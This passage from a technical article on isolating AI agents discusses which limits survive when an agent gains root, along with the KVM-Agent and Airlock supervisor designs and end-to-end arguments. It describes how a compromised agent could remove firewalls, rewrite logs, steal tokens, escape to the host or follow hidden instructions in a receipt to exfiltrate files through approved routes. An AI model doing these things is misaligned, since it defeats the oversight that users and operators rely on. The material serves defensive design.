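| Agent program | Nothing survives if it runs in the guest under the same account. All three survive if it runs on the host, where the guest can't open its files | Nothing survives in the guest, because root can change the program. On the host, all three survive | Nothing survives in the guest, because the kernel controls its memory. On the host, all three survive |
| Browser in the guest | Centrally set policies survive, but saved logins and history don't, because they belong to the user's account | Nothing survives, because root can edit the policies and open the files | Nothing survives, because the kernel controls the browser's memory |
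| Guest's operating system | All three survive if they belong to the system or another account, because the guest's kernel refuses access | Limits and logs don't survive, because root can change them. Credentials survive only if the hypervisor hides them | Limits and logs don't survive, because this kernel enforces and stores them. Credentials survive only if the hypervisor hides them |
| Hypervisor and host | All three survive, because the guest can reach only what the host shares | All three survive, because root's rights end at the guest | All three survive, because only the hypervisor can change the tables that confine the guest |
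| Network gateway and remote service | All three survive, because the agent has no administrative rights on those machines | All three survive, because root's rights end at the guest | All three survive, because the guest's kernel doesn't control those machines |

The tables assume that the layers outside the agent's control have no exploitable flaw and that the gateway is the only way onto the network.

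*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, a system designed on the assumption that an agent will take over its guest virtual machine. KVM-Agent gives a coding agent administrator rights in an Ubuntu guest, usually one for each project, and shares no host folders with it. By default, a firewall inside the guest blocks connections to other devices on the local network, but an agent with root can remove that firewall. Nagashima therefore recommends enforcing network limits outside the guest if they must hold after the agent takes over.

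Account passwords, passkeys and recovery codes stay on the host, while the guest receives tokens that the user can revoke. An agent with root can steal those tokens, so Nagashima advises giving them few permissions and having them expire quickly. For paid model services, users should also set a spending cap that the provider enforces, because a budget alert only reports spending and doesn't stop it.

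An agent with root in the guest can rewrite the logs stored there, so Nagashima treats them as useful for finding faults, but not as evidence. A copy on another machine keeps the entries that arrived before the agent took over, but the agent may be able to send false entries afterwards.

Users with spare hardware can give the agent a separate physical computer. This removes the route from guest to host, but it doesn't restrict the agent's network access or protect credentials that the user puts on the machine.

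### Airlock

An ordinary virtual machine depends on its host. If an agent breaks out of the guest and takes over the host, it can also reach a supervisor running there. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the supervisor keeps working even if the host is hostile.

Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory and processor state the hardware hides from the host. The host still gives them processor time and memory, but can't read what they hold. One of these machines, the workload machine, contains the agent and its tools. The other, called the Airlock machine, contains the supervisor, the user's policies, the real credentials and the software that keeps the log. The workload machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, so its requests go through the Airlock machine:

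1. When the agent opens a network connection, a small program in the workload machine passes the request to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor makes the connection itself and replaces a fake credential with the real one.
3. When any program in the workload machine opens a file, the Airlock machine checks the path against the file policy, then serves or refuses the request.
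4. The Airlock machine records these operations and sends the records to an append-only ledger outside the device. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record. File access doesn't wait.

An agent that takes over the workload machine's kernel can remove the small program and invent requests, but the supervisor still checks each one. If the agent reached the network some other way, for example by taking over the host, it still couldn't get the credentials held in the Airlock machine. An agent that took over the host could presumably read the user's other files there, since Airlock doesn't protect them.

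Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, control its own kernel and cooperate with a malicious host. They trust the hardware, its firmware, everything in the Airlock machine, and the user to choose the right policies. In a process called attestation, the firmware can issue a signed statement of which software the Airlock machine started with, so that an outsider can check it. Attestation doesn't prove that the software is still sound or that the agent is honest.

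Log records already in the ledger remain intact even if an attacker also takes over the Airlock machine. The attacker might be able to hide the last few seconds of file access, but could not hide any encrypted web connection made before the takeover.

The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, but the trusted computing base also includes the Airlock machine's full Linux kernel. That makes the base too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, that people be able to test the monitor completely. Airlock's main advantage is that the agent can reach the trusted code only through two simple virtual devices, one for files and one for connections.

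Abdollahi and colleagues summarise the cost as less than 15 per cent for file performance and the delay of short messages, and half or more of the network bandwidth. The detailed results vary more:

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file access | At most 14 per cent slower |
| Writes that have to reach the disk immediately | 35 per cent lower throughput |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 12 per cent faster |
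| Bandwidth between the agent and the supervisor | 51 to 70 per cent lower |
| Complete tasks by an OpenClaw agent | 7 per cent longer, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds on average |

Despite the loss of bandwidth, even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network card can carry. On average across all the tasks, the agent spent over 70 per cent of the time waiting for the model, which hides much of the added delay. Turning on the external ledger lengthened the average task to 95 seconds.

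These figures come from a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board that lacks the hardware protection Airlock needs. No commercial processor with that protection was available, so the researchers imitated it in software, which makes the times approximate. They also didn't report testing whether a capable agent could escape the system.

Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, and attacks that only stop the system from working. An agent that cooperates with the host might also pass it information through timing or other side effects. Most importantly for everyday use, Airlock doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a remote service that the policy allows. The evaluation also didn't include an agent that clicks. Such an agent would presumably need its whole desktop inside the workload machine, because Airlock can't check clicks on the user's own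 desktop.

Other designs put the check elsewhere. Omega, from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), runs several agents and a trusted monitor in one confidential virtual machine, with the monitor at a higher hardware privilege level. This uses fewer virtual machines than Airlock, but doesn't give the monitor a separate one. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, which governs agents' access requests from a separate hardware layer. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a similar device, with its own processor, could take over the Airlock machine's checks.

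### A limit can survive and still fail

In two of the incidents that taught Anthropic the most, the phishing exercise and the theft of Cowork files through an approved domain, the data left through a permitted route, so the agent didn't need to tamper with anything. Making the same rules harder to tamper with would not have stopped the data from leaving. A limit on an agent with root must survive an attack on the operating system, but that alone isn't sufficient.

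Airlock could have blocked the phishing transfer if the policy had listed only the sites the employee's work required. It might not have stopped the Cowork theft, because its network policy checks the destination and the type of request, and the attacker's upload went to an approved destination.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) helps explain why better checks at a low layer can't solve this alone. It uses the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet for errors, but the file may still get damaged on a disk or in a computer's memory. However reliable the network is, the copying program can be sure of the result only by reading the finished copy and comparing it with the original.

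"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT, where a network checked each packet as it travelled between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but the check didn't cover data while it was in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

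According to the end-to-end argument, some functions need the knowledge of the application at each end of a connection, so a lower layer can provide only an incomplete version of them. The semantic gap leads to the same result, because neither a kernel nor a gateway has the information to decide whether a user wants a payment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* likewise treats kernel mechanisms as a way to enforce decisions, not as a replacement for checks on meaning. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) states that hypervisors, which run virtual machines, "address isolation, not governance".

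Saltzer and colleagues note that encrypting all network traffic can help keep a misbehaving program from exposing information. But encryption doesn't establish whether a particular user has the right to particular data, so the application still needs its own check.

*End-to-end arguments in system design* also warns designers to identify the ends carefully. With a computer-use agent, the agent's program looks like one end because it has the user's request. But once the agent has taken over that program, its account of the request can't be trusted. The ends that matter are the user and the service that carries out the action. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* argues that trust is an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs. A bank that asks the user to confirm a payment on a separate phone connects the two ends without relying on the agent's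 computer.

The analogy has a limit. In the copying example, the program can try again if the comparison fails, so Saltzer and colleagues justify the network's error checks mainly as a way to save time. But once a stolen file has left, a correct check at the far end comes too late to prevent the theft. An early check, even an incomplete one, is therefore much more valuable for security than for copying files.

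This is also the best reply to the objection that an attack can use permitted routes. A low layer can't tell which permitted actions are harmful, but it can reduce the total harm they could do. Anthropic calls this capping the "blast radius". In the Cowork theft, the attacker could take files from the shared workspace, but the virtual machine kept the shell from reaching the rest of the disk. The cap helps only if the user shares little. If the virtual machine contains every document the user owns, they can all be lost even when its isolation withstands every attack from the guest.

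The layer that sets the limit also has to work correctly. Anthropic reports that the standard components it uses, including the hypervisor and gVisor, held up, but the proxy it built itself failed. Airlock relies on well-tested parts of Linux, but its new firmware and supervisor code have been far less exposed to attackers.

### The expense claim with root

If the agent has root on the employee's laptop and follows the hidden text in the receipt, it can open the neighbouring folder even when the company's policy or another account's permissions were meant to keep it out. It can also stop a proxy on the laptop, delete local logs and take the finance website's session from the browser.

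The limits that still hold are the ones other machines enforce. A gateway can refuse a connection to the attacker's site if the laptop has no other way onto the internet. The finance website can hold the claim until the employee confirms the amount on a phone. But the website accepts uploads, so the agent can still attach the neighbouring files to the claim. The agent can also delete the originals from the laptop.

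The limits on the employee's files and on the network still hold if the agent has root only in a virtual machine, with the receipts folder shared as read-only and the gateway outside the guest. The agent can, however, remove the guest's firewall and rewrite the guest's logs.

The agent can still misuse the finance website's session, because the employee logged in from the guest. If the employee becomes suspicious, besides deleting the virtual machine, they have to end the website session and revoke the agent's tokens from a device that the agent doesn't control. Nagashima notes that stolen tokens remain valid after the machine is gone.
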